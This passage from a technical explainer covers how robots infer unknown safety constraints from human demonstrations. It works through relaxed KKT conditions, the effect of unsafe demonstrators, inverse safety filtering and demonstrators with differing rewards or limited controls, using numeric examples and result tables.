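- In the first, two demonstrators pass the obstacle on the same side. Under the global assumption, the learner proves that a sizeable area is unsafe. Under the local one, it proves nothing about any area, because an obstacle as thin as a line would explain both paths.
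- In the second, the demonstrations reveal enough of the obstacle that both assumptions recover it completely.
- In the third, the demonstration is only locally optimal. Under the global assumption, the learner may mark safe ground as unsafe, whereas the local assumption gives a correct result.

In practice, the learner can sample only some of the lower-cost trajectories, so it does not always learn more from the global assumption, as the bartender experiment showed.

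Human demonstrations are rarely even locally optimal. For such demonstrations, the relaxed KKT method minimizes violations of two conditions. The constraints' pushes must balance the pull of the cost, and only a constraint the trajectory touches can push. Chou and colleagues state that a conservative result is difficult to guarantee in this case.

For example, the point robot's best stop was at (0, 1), at the top edge of the obstacle, with a cost of 4. A demonstrator who leaves a small gap and stops at (0, 1.1) has a cost of 4.42, about 10% more. Yet the KKT conditions hold exactly if the edge is at 1.1 and its multiplier is 4.4, so the violation is zero and gives the learner no sign of the gap.

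A second demonstrator can reveal the error. If someone else stops at (0, 1), the edge cannot be higher than 1, because the relaxed version still requires every demonstration to be safe. The total violation is then smallest, at 0.44, when the edge is at exactly 1, which is correct. But if all the demonstrators leave the same gap, the estimate stays at 1.1.

In this example, the error only makes the robot keep more distance than necessary. Chou and colleagues report that the sets they learned from inefficient demonstrations still tended to be conservative, as in the bartender experiment, but an engineer can't assume the same for a new task without checking.

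### When a demonstrator breaks the constraint

None of these remedies helps against unsafe demonstrations, because they all still treat every state a demonstrator visited as safe. The cutoff, the probabilities, the slack variables and the relaxed KKT conditions change only what the learner infers from lower-cost trajectories or from efficiency.

One unsafe demonstrator can override the evidence from many safe ones. Suppose 50 commuters avoid the old bridge because of its weight limit, and one drives across anyway. The bridge is now a visited cell, so the learner treats it as safe. The 50 detours imply that something on the bridge route is unsafe, but once other drivers have used the lane and the market square, no candidate can satisfy that requirement. The grid method resolves such a conflict by discarding the lower-cost trajectory, which corrects false labels when the demonstrators are reliable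 but here discards the evidence from all 50 commuters who obeyed the limit.

The effect of a violation on the estimated safe set depends on the assumed shape of the constraint. On a grid, a violation adds only the forbidden cells that the demonstrator entered. If the safe set is assumed to be a box, a demonstrator who goes 0.1 units past one side at a single point can add a slab 0.1 units thick across that entire side. The learner can then certify unsafe states that no demonstrator visited, because it uses the box assumption to certify unvisited states.

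The convex hull has the same weakness. Suppose the driver at (4, 0) had been at (8, 0), twice the limit for speeding. The hull of (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 4) has an area of 16, and a quarter of it lies beyond the speeding limit. CoCoRL would then certify some policies that exceed the limit without resembling the unsafe driver, such as one at (5, 1), which speeds less than that driver and tailgates a little.

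Collecting more demonstrations does not fix these problems. Additional safe demonstrations do not remove the unsafe states from the guaranteed-safe set, and each additional demonstrator may add a violation. If each of 200 drivers has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 87%. The earlier bounds on how many demonstrations CoCoRL needs, including the one for noisy demonstrators, assume that every demonstration is safe. Someone who collects a large dataset therefore needs an independent way to remove violations, which is difficult when the constraint is unknown.

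### Observing the correction itself

Much of the trouble with inefficient demonstrators comes from the learner having to guess what they would have done without the constraint. *Inverse Safety Filtering* removes this guess for robots with safety filters. An observer that knows both the intended and the corrected action can attribute the difference to the constraint, even if the intended action was poor.

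For a circular obstacle with radius r and centre θ, let h be the squared distance from the robot to θ, minus r². The filter requires that

h(next position) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current position)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose r is 1 metre and γ is 0.5. A robot at position 0 on a line intends to move forward 3 metres, but its filter allows only 2. Because the filter makes the smallest possible change, the condition holds exactly:

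(θ − 2)² − 1 = 0.5 (θ² − 1)

The solutions are θ = 1 and θ = 7. The correction pushed the robot back, so the obstacle must be ahead of its new position, and the centre is at 7.

The result depends on how accurately the observer knows the intended action. If the robot had meant to move 2 metres but the observer believed it had meant to move 3, the observer would infer an obstacle at 7 that does not exist. In the experiments, the robots could work out one another's intentions because they shared a goal and a planner. An observer has no such planner to run for a person. The observer also can't infer an obstacle unless it caused the filter to correct the robot's action.

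In 100 simulated runs, pairs of robots had to stay close together while moving past two or three obstacles that only one of them might know about. The table compares the method with one that searches for an obstacle position that reproduces the filtered action.

| | Solving the filter's KKT conditions | Searching for a matching position |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles found | 90% | 80% |
| False obstacles per run | 0.0 | 7.4 |
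| Average position error | 0.001 | 1.497 |
| Collisions per run | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The filter's gradual braking was essential. When the filter only prohibited entering the obstacle, the KKT method found 19% of the obstacles. The robot that knew about an obstacle reacted so late that the other robot had often already collided with it.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the whole team stays safe even if only one robot has identified the obstacle. That robot keeps an extra distance from the obstacle equal to the largest permitted gap between the robots. If the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and the robots are never more than 2 metres apart, the informed robot stays at least 3 metres from the obstacle's centre, so the others are always at least 1 metre from the centre.

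In a hardware test, a rope connected two four-legged robots, and only the rear one had information about the obstacles. The front robot inferred the obstacles in time to steer around an object and pass through a gap between two walls.

### Demonstrators with limited equipment

Some demonstrators are slow because of their equipment. A joystick may move only one axis of a robot arm at a time, so a person has to make a diagonal movement in separate stages. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, study how a robot can outperform such demonstrators.

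One of their tasks shows how a constraint learner could be misled when theAI robot and the demonstrator can move in different ways. On a grid, the demonstrator can move only horizontally and vertically, and reaches the opposite corner by following the top row and then the rightmost column. The robot can also move diagonally. On a 10-by-10 grid, the demonstrator needs 18 moves and the robot only 9. A learner that assumed the demonstrator could move diagonally would conclude that something blocks the diagonal.

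Methods that use lower-cost trajectories can solve this problem by applying the demonstrator's control limits instead of the robot's. If the learner generates only trajectories that the demonstrator could have carried out with the joystick, the original inference is valid again. The robot can then use its full range of movement within the guaranteed-safe set. This solution requires knowing the equipment's limits.

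Li and colleagues learn a reward for progress instead of a constraint. A neural network learns from the demonstrations to estimate how close each state is to the goal, measured by the number of steps remaining. The robot then explores and earns reward for getting closer. Where the network's estimate is uncertain, the program interpolates between reliable estimates for other states on the robot's path. On a real robot arm, the resulting policy picked up an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for direct imitation.

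The method treats demonstrators' detours as inefficiency, whereas a constraint learner treats them as evidence of a constraint. This would be risky where some detours were made for safety. If a person steered the arm around a glass of water, the robot might learn that the direct path is faster. You can't tell from a demonstration alone whether a detour was inefficient or made for safety, so the learner also needs information about either what the demonstrator was able to do or which areas are safe.

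### Demonstrators who want different things

A detour can also reflect a preference. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) consider demonstrators who obey the same constraint but have different rewards, which the learner does not know. In their grid world, some demonstrators like grass and others like rocks, and none may enter water. A learner that assumed they all liked grass might mistake a rock-lover's detour around it for evidence that grass is forbidden.

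The recordings do not state which type of traveller made them. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each recording came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's reward to fit the recordings that probably belong to it.
3. Forbid the unvisited cells that make all the recordings more probable, one at a time, until the improvement is too small.

The third step extends Scobee and Sastry's procedure to several rewards, and it has no containment guarantee. With ten recordings of each type, the algorithm found the water but also forbade some harmless cells that nobody had visited.

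On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues report an error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But most of this improvement does not come from distinguishing between types. Their algorithm did almost as well on the same mixed recordings when they ran it with a single type.

| Average over 50 runs | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the learned constraint | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
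| Forbidden cells found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Cells marked as forbidden that really were | 85.7% | 86.9% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. One likely reason is that the algorithm never forbids a visited cell, so a rock-lover's path clears the rocks and a grass-lover's path clears the grass whatever rewards the learner assigns to them. Even with two types, the algorithm missed 4.5% of the forbidden cells on average, so a planner that treated every cell it did not mark as forbidden as safe could enter the water. The user also has to specify the number of types in advance, and that number is rarely known for recordings of real people.
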